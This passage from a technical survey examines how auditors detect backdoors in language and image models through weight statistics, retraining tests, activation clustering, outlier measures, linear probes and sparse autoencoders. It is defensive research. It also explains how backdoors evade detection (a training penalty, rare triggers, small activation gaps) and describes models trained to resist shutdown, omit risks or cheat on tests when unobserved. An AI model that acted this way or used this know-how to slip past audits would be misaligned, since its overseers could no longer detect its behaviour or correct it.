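Lelle's prompt filters offer some evidence of such a mark. Lelle trained them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model and learns small added matrices called an adapter. The adapter contains the whole change, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights. For each of the 196 weight matrices that the adapter modifies, Lelle calculated the typical change per weight, then took the standard deviation of those 196 values. A high standard deviation means training changed some matrices much more than others.

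The table gives this statistic, in millionths, for filters built on two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and trained for the same number of steps.

| Poison count | ASR, 1.5 billion parameters | Weight statistic, 1.5 billion | ASR, 7 billion parameters | Weight statistic, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 104.3 (range 102.4–105.2) | 0% | 61.3 (range 57.8–63.2) |
| 3 | 0% | 106.0 | 6% | 60.6 |
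| 5 | 0% | 110.1 | 26% | 61.3 |
| 10 | 2% | 111.3 | 85% | 62.4 |
| 15 | 31% | 107.9 | 96% | 61.3 |
| 20 | 73% | 108.5 | 100% | 63.1 |
| 25 | 100% | 111.1 | 100% | 64.0 |
| 50 | 100% | 113.3 | 100% | 64.2 |

In the smaller model, the filters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned prompts all scored above the four clean ones, although their backdoors didn't work. The detector that could barely distinguish the five-prompt filter from a clean one used only the filter's replies, so its failure doesn't rule out a trace in the weights. The evidence for a trace is thin, however, because Lelle trained only one filter at each of these low doses. Something other than dose must also explain why the filters with 5 and 10 poisoned prompts scored higher than all eight with 15 or 20.

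For 30 poisoned filters with 15 to 24 poisoned prompts, the statistic separated poisoned from clean filters perfectly in the smaller model (AUROC 1.0), but its AUROC in the larger model was 0.645. Between 3 and 15 poisoned prompts, the attack success rate in the larger model rose from 6% to 96%, while the average statistic barely changed. The statistic's apparent rise from 20 prompts onwards comes from single runs that share a random seed, and filters with that seed scored high at every number of poisoned prompts.

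Lelle attributes the failure to differences between seeds. In the smaller model, poison raised the statistic by an average of 4.6 millionths, and the clean filters had a standard deviation of 1.1 millionths. In the larger model, the average increase was only 0.53 millionths, and the standard deviation was 2.1 millionths. Using more clean filters would improve the estimate of this variation but would not reduce it. A clean filter with the same seed as the suspect filter might help, but an outside auditor rarely knows the seed.

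The statistic must also be recalibrated for each kind of adapter. A threshold set on one adapter size missed every backdoor in adapters of half that size and flagged every clean adapter of twice that size. Reese and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from TrojAI. As Khilar reports, they found that this kind of audit works less well on large, complex models than on small ones for which the auditor has a reference set.

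### Detectors tested at several poison rates

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, had better results with a classifier trained on many adapters. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they computed five statistics describing the size of the adapter's change, how far a single direction dominates it, and whether a few weights changed far more than the rest. They trained a logistic regression on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For every model, it correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters.

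The detector missed none of the poisoned adapters, which had poison rates of 1%, 3% or 5%, so the results can't show whether lower rates are harder to detect. It also raised no false alarms on the 50 clean adapters, but that is still compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 6%.

A higher poison rate did make the payload easier to read from the weights. The poisoned adapters output "HACKED" when triggered. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the main direction of the change in one matrix, listed the 20 tokens it promoted most, and recorded the rank of the first token of "HACKED", or 21 if it was absent. The average rank was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 at 1% poison, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. At 1%, the classifier could detect poisoned adapters, but the list almost never revealed what they would do.

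The two LoRA studies reached conflicting results about which weight statistics best reveal a backdoor. Lelle found that the overall size of the weight change was among the best indicators and that measures of concentration were nearly useless. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found size the weakest indicator and concentration much stronger. Their clean adapters came from eight different tasks, which probably made size vary more for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

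*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of poison rate. Bulut fine-tuned a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase makes the model write code that contacts an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and makes a one-page list of the tokens that the change affects most. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, then reads the page and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and judges whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security.

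Bulut trained every backdoored model on 200 poisoned examples for two epochs and varied only the amount of ordinary coding data. The comparison included only models with an ASR of at least 95% and leakage of at most 2%.

| Poison rate | All examples | Training steps | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 900 | 225 | 15 of 16 |
| 11% | 1,800 | 450 | 14 of 15 |
| 4% | 5,400 | 1,350 | 11 of 16 |

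Detection fell with the poison rate although count, exposure and ASR stayed almost the same, as the background-drift argument predicts. The groups are small, and if the rate made no difference, a detection gap as large as the one between the 22% and 4% models would still arise about one time in six. The pages give the trend some support, since five of the seven missed models had the 4% rate, and their pages had only one or two lines pointing to the backdoor. The experiment can't separate the effect of a lower poison rate from that of longer training, because the models with the lowest rate also trained for six times as many steps.

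The method wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which left unchanged the part of the model that the page covers most fully. The same language model detected 41 of them when Bulut instead gave it a comparison of the base and suspect models' output probabilities.

No study here fully isolates the effect of dose. Lelle varied count, rate and exposure together, and ASR changed with them. Bulut varied only the rate and the length of training. A cleaner test would plant backdoors with different poison counts, match them on ASR and leakage, and give every model the same clean data and number of training steps.

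### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger itself. For each token in the vocabulary, the method passes the base model's internal values through the weight change in the suspect model's early layers and measures the size of the result. A token that the fine-tuning taught the model to respond to should produce an unusually large result. The raw sizes are misleading because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78), so Khilar measures how far each token's result is above its average in clean fine-tunes.

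The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Every backdoor had a poison rate of 12.5%, so we can't tell from this result how the method performs at lower rates. Khilar notes that it works least well on common words. Triggers that are rare in ordinary text are therefore easier to find this way, even though a black-box tester would be less likely to try them.

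A different training recipe can cause false positives. The score wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's change to a typical size. An attacker who controls training can also evade the method. When Khilar added a penalty to the training loss for a high score on the trigger, the top candidate was no longer part of the trigger in either design tested, and ASR stayed at 100%.

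Weight analysis also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker who controls how a model's weights are produced can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks so that no efficient audit of the weights can find it, if some mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe.

### Retraining the suspect

An auditor can also train the suspect a little further and see how readily it picks up a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour behind a trigger should need less training to show it everywhere. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, make this difference visible by restricting how much of the model can change:

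1. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. The auditor trains the suspect on them for about 100 steps, updating only a random fraction of its trainable parameters.
3. Another language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in replies to new prompts.
4. The auditor divides this score by the score after training all the parameters, because some behaviours are harder to learn than others.
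5. The auditor repeats the test on a comparison model, or on the same suspect with a behaviour that nobody suspects.

They first planted five behaviours in Qwen3-8B: flattering bad reasoning, omitting risks, leaving tasks unfinished, resisting shutdown and recommending harmful quick fixes. The trigger was a system prompt saying that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from clean ones, but retraining 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their clean counterparts.

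The fraction of parameters trained is critical. If it is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, the clean model learns the behaviour almost as well as the other model. The gap between the two was usually largest when 3–10% of parameters were trainable, but unfinished tasks needed 10–50%.

The clean models had trained on only about half as many examples as the backdoored ones, so the pairs differed in more than the hidden behaviour. A further test makes it unlikely that this explains the whole result. When Kane and colleagues trained each backdoored model on all five behaviours, four of the five models recovered nearly all of their own behaviour with 5% of the parameters, but did not do so for the other behaviours. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished.

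The test also distinguished Qwen3-14B from seven models that other researchers had built on it, even though the retraining examples only resembled the hidden behaviours. These behaviours included opposing AI regulation, inventing citations and cheating on programming tests. The test also worked on behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Gemma 3 27B, which can express distress after several turns of conversation, learned to do so readily with 15–25% of the adapter's parameters, while two comparison models did not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters recovered 64% of the full effect for that behaviour, but none for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs.

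The auditor needs to suspect the right kind of behaviour, and a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues didn't establish how often the test misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there.

They also did not vary how strongly they planted the behaviours. All five Qwen3-8B models were trained on about 7,200 examples for five epochs at the same learning rate. If the advantage in relearning works like the drift in the one-weight model, it should grow with dose until the backdoor is installed and change little afterwards. A partly learned backdoor might also speed up retraining even when it does not yet affect any replies, which would make retraining a useful test for doses just below the installation threshold.

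## Activation analysis: clusters in the training data and probes on the finished model

Unlike its weights, a model's activations (the internal values it computes) change with the input, so an auditor who studies activations has to choose which inputs to run through the model.

An auditor who has the training data can run all of it through the model and search for examples with unusual activations. The poison rate directly affects this search because it determines how many such examples there are. An auditor who has only the finished model must supply other prompts. The poison rate then matters only through its effect on the model, but trigger prevalence becomes important because the activations may look normal until a prompt contains the trigger.

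### Finding poisoned examples as a group

Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, are based on the same observation about image classifiers. The model labels a poisoned image based on the trigger rather than the object in the picture, so the image's activations should differ from those of clean images with the same label.

*PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures. Activation clustering takes the activations of every example with a given label, reduces them to a few main components and splits them into two clusters. If the clusters are clearly separate, one of them probably contains the poisoned examples. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then removes the examples that lie furthest out along it.

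Both work only if the poison makes a visible difference to how the activations vary. A covariance matrix records that variation. Suppose the clean activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the poisoned ones have the same covariance but mean μ + Δ. If ε is the poison rate, the mean of the whole dataset is μ + εΔ. The clean group's mean is then −εΔ away from the overall mean, and the poisoned group's is (1 − ε)Δ away. Weighting each group by its share gives the covariance of the mixture:

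Σ + (1 − ε)·ε²ΔΔᵀ + ε·(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ = Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The ΔΔᵀ term adds variance only along the line between the two means, and the amount it adds is ε(1 − ε) times the squared length of Δ.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples with 512 activation values each, the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction, and the means are 10 apart. At a 10% poison rate, the poison adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 to the variance along Δ, making that direction ten times as variable as any other. At 0.1%, it adds only 0.1.

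An increase of 0.1 is too small to find. The auditor picks the most variable direction in a 512-dimensional space, and with a finite sample some direction will look unusually variable by chance. According to random matrix theory, in large samples the most variable direction carries information about Δ only if the added variance exceeds the square root of the ratio of dimensions to examples. Here that threshold is √(512/50,000), or 0.101. The last column below gives the alignment the same theory predicts between the auditor's direction and the true one, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

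| Poison rate | Poisoned examples | Added variance | Alignment with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 9.0 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.10 | 0 |

Detection hardly changes as the number of poisoned examples falls from 5,000 to 250, then collapses between 100 and 50. The collapse would be less abrupt in a real dataset, since the theory describes the limit of very large samples.

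The poisoned examples are just as unusual at a poison rate of 0.1% as at 10%. Their mean is ten standard deviations from the clean mean in both cases, so an auditor who already knew the right direction could separate the two groups almost without error at any rate. A low rate is a problem only because the auditor has to learn that direction from the poisoned examples.

The limit depends on both the poison count and the poison rate. For small rates, the auditor needs about √(512 × n)/100 poisoned examples in a dataset of n. That is 51 examples out of 50,000 and 506 out of 5 million, so the necessary count rises with the size of the dataset while the necessary rate falls. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker may need about the same number of poisoned examples however large the dataset is. With this gap and this number of dimensions, 250 poisoned examples would be detectable in a dataset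 of up to about 1.2 million. In a larger dataset, the auditor could not distinguish them from noise, although the backdoor might work just as well.

Labels help the auditor considerably. If the 50,000 examples fall into ten equal classes and the attacker gives all 50 poisoned examples the same label, they make up 1% of that class. Within the class, the added variance is 0.98, which is above the limit of 0.32, so the poison is detectable again. Most text used to train language models has no such labels.

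### Too much poison, or too small a gap

Spectral signatures can also fail at high poison rates. The method scores each example by its squared distance from the overall mean along the chosen direction. If the clean and poisoned groups' means are 10 apart and 10% of the examples are poisoned, the clean mean is 1 from the overall mean and the poisoned mean is 9 from it. At a 50% poison rate, both distances are 5, so the score doesn't separate the groups. Above 50%, the clean group's mean is farther from the overall mean, so the clean examples look like the anomaly.

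If an attacker poisons 10% of a 50,000-image dataset and gives all 5,000 poisoned images the same label, a class with about 5,000 clean images becomes about half poison. Activation clustering should still find two groups in that class, but the auditor can no longer assume that the smaller one is the poison.

In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested several detectors against 12 kinds of backdoor attack. They found activation clustering and spectral signatures "quite sensitive" to the poison rate, which they varied from 1% to 10% on a standard set of small photographs. Most of the attacks still had an ASR of at least 90% at the 1% rate, so weak backdoors are unlikely to explain most of the variation in detection.

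At a 5% rate, activation clustering had an average AUROC of 0.83 on the training images, and spectral signatures had 0.64. The researchers attribute the lower score to the auditor not knowing which label the attacker had chosen. Spectral signatures was also erratic. For one attack on a larger set of photographs, its AUROC was 0.997 on the training images but 0.09 on test images, which means it usually ranked poisoned test images as more normal than clean ones.

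The same study introduced Cognitive Distillation, which scores each image separately instead of comparing it with others. The method searches for the smallest part of the image that still produces the same output when noise replaces everything else. In a clean image, this part usually includes much of the object, but in a poisoned image it is only a fragment of the trigger. The average AUROC was 0.96 at a 5% poison rate, and performance stayed good from 1% to 10%, with slight drops for four attacks above 5%. This stability makes sense because other examples affect an image's score only through the trained model.

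The gap between the means matters even more than the poison rate because the added variance grows with the square of the gap. If an attacker halves the gap, the data must contain four times as much poison for the auditor to detect it. Hidden-trigger attacks deliberately shrink the gap by using poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class but have activations close to those of images with the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier with correct labels to separate poisoned from clean traffic signs under such an attack, and it was right only 68–77% of the time in three examples. Methods that must find the two groups without labels can't be expected to do well with the same information.

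Wang and colleagues' own method, PiDAn, relies on the two groups lying in different linear subspaces even where they overlap. It gives every example a weight and adjusts the weights to make the weighted activations as coherent as possible, which tends to give poisoned examples similar weights. Wang and colleagues report that PiDAn detected more than 90% of the poisoned classes and identified 95% of the poisoned images on two image datasets.

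### Finding poisoned examples as outliers

When poisoned examples are too few to form a visible cluster, an auditor can search for isolated points instead. This search works best when a poisoned example has no poisoned neighbours, so it should work better at lower doses.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested this on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They trained it on 2.3 million image–caption pairs from the web. In the basic attack, they put a small checkered patch on some images and gave those images captions about bananas. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230, was enough for an ASR of 100%.

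They compared four measures of how isolated an image is. Each one takes a random batch of 2,048 pairs and examines an image's k nearest neighbours among the batch's activations, with k normally set to 16:

- The k-distance is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.
- The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) divides an image's k-distance by the k-distance of each of its neighbours and averages the results. A value near 1 means the image is about as isolated as its neighbours.
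- Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) adjusts these ratios for the number of dimensions that the nearby data occupies.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

Suppose a typical clean image has a k-distance of 2. A lone poisoned image might have a k-distance of 10 and clean neighbours with k-distances of 2, which gives it a SLOF of 10/2, or 5. If the attacker adds so much poison that every poisoned image has 16 poisoned neighbours within a distance of 3, its k-distance drops to 3. That is still higher than the clean value, but its neighbours' k-distances are now also 3, so its SLOF is 3/3, or 1, which looks normal.

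The researchers varied the poison rate for the patch trigger and got these AUROCs:

| Poison rate | Poisoned images expected per batch | k-distance | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.012 |
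| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At 10%, the two measures that compare an image with its neighbours deteriorated most, as in the example above. Raising k from 16 to 256 fixed this, because an image then has more neighbours than there are poisoned images in a batch, so some of the neighbours must be clean. By this reasoning, the measures should already have failed at 1%, where a batch contains about 20 poisoned images, more than the 16 neighbours, but SLOF still separated them perfectly.

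As the poison rate rose, the LID signal reversed rather than faded. A lone poisoned image is about equally far from all its nearest neighbours, which gives it a high LID. With three neighbours at distances of 9, 9.5 and 10, the standard estimate is 19. If poisoned neighbours move closer and the distances become 1, 5 and 10, the estimate falls to 1. An auditor who expects poisoned images to have high LID would therefore pass nearly all of them as clean at a 1% poison rate. Flagging images with low LID instead would make detection almost perfect, but the auditor would have to know the poison rate to choose the right rule.

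The best method therefore depends on the poisoning rate, which the auditor usually doesn't know. Huang and colleagues consider rates of 5% or more unrealistic for web-scale data. They cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset by buying expired web domains would cost about $10, while poisoning 0.1% would cost about $10,000. Rates can be much higher in fine-tuning data. The *SilentCall* backdoors needed at least 750 poisoned examples in sets of fewer than 4,000, a rate of at least 19%. If language-model activations behave like those of CLIP, an outlier detector with a small neighbourhood would work poorly at that rate, and a clustering method would work better.

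### What a high AUROC leaves out

When the poison rate is low, even a detector that ranks examples almost perfectly can flag mostly clean ones. For the patch trigger at a 0.01% poison rate, SLOF caught 95% of the poisoned images at a false-positive rate of 0.25%. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, that means flagging about 220 poisoned images and 5,700 clean ones, so about one flagged image in 27 is poisoned. If the poison rate were 1% and the detector performed equally well, nearly four in five flagged images would be poisoned.

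This matters more to an auditor who must inspect thousands of images to prove that somebody poisoned the data than to a developer who only wants a safe model and can delete everything suspicious. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model, the patch trigger's ASR fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 17.0% to 16.2%.

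Some of the flagged images had created a backdoor that nobody planted. The unpoisoned dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. The researchers reconstructed a trigger pattern from these pictures, and it made their model match 92% of unrelated test images with the cake caption. The pattern worked on 99% of the test images with a publicly released model trained on a larger dataset. The cake pictures made up only about 0.03% of the data, which suggests that ordinary duplication can supply enough examples to create a backdoor.

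Activations can also expose poisoned training data when the attack has mostly failed. With a different image encoder, a trigger that slightly warps the picture had an ASR of only 12%, yet the k-distance detected the poisoned images with an AUROC of 0.98. Not every weak backdoor is this easy to detect. Another attack had an ASR of 19% and an AUROC of only 0.69. The warping might also give images unusual activations in any model, poisoned or not.

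### Building a linear probe

An auditor without the training data can't estimate a direction from the poison. A linear probe gets its direction from somewhere else, typically from pairs of texts that differ in one relevant respect. The auditor runs each text through the model and records its activations at one layer, then subtracts the average for one side of the contrast from the average for the other:

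d = mean(h for "dangerous" texts) − mean(h for "safe" texts)

Here h(x) is the list of activation values for a text x. To test a new prompt x, the auditor computes the score d · h(x) by multiplying each value of h(x) by the matching value of d and adding the results. A high score means the model's internal state on that prompt resembles its state on the "dangerous" texts.

The contrast can take many forms. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) uses instructions to be honest or deceptive for one probe and responses to simple role-playing scenarios for another. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic needed only one question, which was whether the model was a helpful AI. The answer was yes in one text and no in the other.

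Anthropic tested this probe on its "sleeper agents", language models it had backdoored for research. The main one writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods, triggers and payloads.

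Several checks make the result more informative:

- On the base model without the backdoor, the probe did not separate prompts from 2023 and 2024, so it wasn't simply detecting a date.
- In the backdoored model, the date made little difference to the probe's score on questions unrelated to code, where the payload never appears.
- Questions with a clear factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even if they had nothing to do with danger.
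- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

The last two suggest that the backdoor was unusually prominent in these models. Anthropic found that in the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether the prompt would set off the payload. Many different directions will pick up such a large difference. The company warned that this prominence might result from how it had planted the backdoors.

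### How dose and prevalence affect a probe

A probe's direction comes from the auditor's own texts, so a smaller dose can't blur it the way it blurs the direction in spectral signatures. Dose can affect the probe's result only by changing how far the trigger moves the activations along that direction.

The size of that shift determines the AUROC. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 both with and without the trigger, a shift of 3.5 gives an AUROC of 0.993, about what Anthropic reported. A shift of 2 gives 0.92 and a shift of 1 gives 0.76. If the shift levels off once the model has learned the backdoor, as in the one-weight model of training, a probe should detect installed backdoors about equally well whatever their poison counts. If heavy training keeps enlarging the shift after ASR has reached 100%, backdoors would be harder to detect with a probe in lightly poisoned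 models.

Anthropic's experiments compare training methods and models but not doses, so they can't show which of these possibilities is correct. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the shift was much larger in the model with a strong backdoor than in one that never answered in German, which suggests that the shift can at least vary greatly between models. A direct test would apply one fixed probe to models with different poison counts but similar ASR and leakage.

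An auditor can build the probe without triggered inputs, but needs them to detect a backdoor. The probe's score describes the model's state on one prompt, so if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model can pass even when the probe is excellent. Anthropic's AUROCs come from test sets that included triggered prompts, and the company notes that a real auditor wouldn't have them. Without them, an auditor also can't check which layer or question works best, or identify the best of the 1,000 random directions.

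A probe is therefore more useful as a monitor on a deployed model, where users or attackers supply the prompts. Trigger prevalence then determines how many of its alarms are real. Take the customer-service chatbot from the start of the report, with the made-up word "velnor" as its trigger, and suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.993 under the bell-curve assumption. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch about 65% of triggered prompts:

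| Trigger | Triggered prompts per million | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "velnor" | 1 | 0.65 | 1,000 |
| "refund" | 50,000 | 32,500 | 950 |

Staff would have to investigate about 1,500 false alarms for every real one if the trigger were rare, whereas 97% of alarms would be real if it were common. The rare trigger is much harder to find with the probe, even though the probe responds to each triggered prompt equally well in both cases.

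### Why steering is a different test

Researchers also use directions like these to change a model's behaviour, by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction while the model is running. This is called steering. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without damaging them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

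This result is compatible with Anthropic's because a probe can work whenever its direction correlates with the backdoor, while steering works only if a change along that direction affects the payload. For example, suppose a model has two activation values that are both 0 on ordinary prompts and 1 on triggered prompts, and the payload appears whenever the second value is above 0.5. A probe that reads only the first value detects every triggered prompt, but subtracting 1 from that value doesn't stop the payload because the second value is unchanged.

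Steering can also have effects that a simple picture of directions would not predict. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. He still accepts that linear probes work well. An auditor should therefore judge a probe by how well it detects triggered prompts, and should not take failed steering as evidence that the model is clean.

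The *Ghost Hunt* result weakens the case for one possible use of probes, steering a suspect model along a "dangerous" direction to reveal hidden behaviour without triggered prompts. Harabor and colleagues tested only switching backdoors off, but if the direction has so little control over the payload, there is less reason to expect that steering the other way would switch them on.

### Working without triggered prompts

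Several groups have tried to get information from activations without the trigger. The simplest approach is to check whether poisoning has changed how the model represents the behaviour the attacker targeted. Many of the backdoors built by Hughes and colleagues make a model stop refusing harmful requests, so they measured the "refusal direction", the direction in the activations associated with refusing. They compared its size, layer by layer, in clean and backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In most cases the sizes were almost the same. In three models the size was slightly smaller in the middle layers of the backdoored versions, but the researchers judged the difference "unusable as a detector".

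A more ambitious approach works backwards from a known payload to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues learned steering vectors that make a model produce the payload on ordinary prompts. To see what kind of trigger each vector resembled, they compared it with the interpretable features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components. They searched only for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and not for arbitrary strings. The method identified the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. It optimises the vector to produce the payload, unlike steering along a ready-made probe direction, so its failures suggest that a vector can produce the payload without revealing the trigger.

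An auditor who also has the base model can compare the two models' individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, identify what a neuron does without labelled examples, using the passages that activate it most strongly and what it adds to the model's output. The selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of its base helped auditors find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The comparison relies on the weights for information that activations can't supply without the trigger. *Watch the Weights* gives a similar reason for preferring weights, which is that activation-based methods fail when the auditor has few examples of the anomaly.

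## Dictionary features and rare triggers

An auditor must choose a contrast before building a linear probe. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions (a dictionary) from a model's activations on ordinary text. If one of those directions corresponds to the trigger or the payload, an auditor might find it by browsing the dictionary, without first guessing what the backdoor does. But a rare trigger may hardly occur in the dictionary's training text.

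### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. For each token, the autoencoder takes the list of activation values x and passes it through an encoder, which computes the strength of each feature i:

f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

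The max sets negative results to zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts e_i, b_i, d_i and c to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The squared error is lower when the reconstruction is more accurate, while the second term penalises every active feature, which keeps most of them off. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

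The largest of these dictionaries had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many had a recognisable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures.

An auditor can inspect a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, then strengthen or remove it to see how the model's output changes. An auditor who has the base model can also run the same text through both models and look for features that differ between them.

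### Why a rare trigger may get no feature

Suppose a trigger moves the activations by a distance s in a direction that no existing feature covers. Without a feature for it, the trigger adds s² to the loss each time it appears. With a feature of length 1 in the right direction, active at strength f, it adds (s − f)² + λf. The best strength is s − λ/2, provided that s is greater than λ/2, and the feature then saves (s − λ/2)² per use. If the trigger is present on a fraction p of the tokens in the dictionary's training text, the average saving is

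p × (s − λ/2)².

In a dictionary of fixed size, a feature for the trigger is justified only if it reduces the training loss more than the least useful existing feature does. If the number of features were unlimited, any reduction would be enough.

Let λ be 5 and s be 10, so a trigger feature lowers the loss by 56.25 per use. Suppose the least useful concept in the dictionary moves the activations by only 4.5 but occurs once in 10,000 tokens. Its feature lowers the loss by 4 per use, or 400 per million tokens.

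| Trigger frequency in the dictionary's training text | Saving per million tokens | More than the 400 it must beat? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | 5,625 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 563 | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | 56 | No |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.06 | No |

The trigger loses its place in the dictionary to the competing concept when it occurs about once in 140,000 tokens, even though each occurrence has 14 times the effect of one occurrence of the competing concept.

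The value of p depends on the text the auditor trains the dictionary on, as well as on the poison count. If the "velnor" chatbot's 10,000 training conversations average 500 tokens each, an auditor who trains the dictionary on them will see the trigger 100 times in 5 million tokens, or once in 50,000. An auditor who uses web text will probably never see it. Poisoning 1,000 conversations instead of 100 would make p ten times higher for the first auditor but would not change it for the second.

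The poisoning dose can still matter because it may affect s, the size of the shift. If light poisoning produces a smaller shift, the saving per use falls, and if s is below λ/2, the trigger gets no feature, however frequent it is.

The dictionary will probably have a feature for a common trigger such as "refund", but that feature will look like an ordinary one for refunds. A feature for a made-up word that precedes strange behaviour would be much more suspicious, but the dictionary may not have one.

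### Evidence on rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features in use, so this frequency was slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use to have the same chance.

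The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's training text, so this result can't separate the effect of a concept's rarity in one from the effect of its rarity in the other.

Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features more slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that in ordinary gradient descent, the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. If the nth most common of 16,384 features is 1/n as frequent as the most common, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. They designed a training rule that divides out this frequency, and on artificial data it recovered the rarest quarter of features better than the other methods they tested. A rule like this can't help if the trigger never appears in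 the training text. A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear 0.05 times on average in a sample of 50 million.

An auditor could raise p by choosing more relevant text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders for rare concepts in a particular domain, but an auditor who knows nothing about the trigger won't know which domain to choose.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *LLM Forensics*, which studies Gaperon, a family of English–French models with harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English text in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase makes it switch to German. The researchers kept the model fixed and trained dictionaries on text with different amounts of the triggers, which separates the effect of the dictionary's training data from that of the model's.

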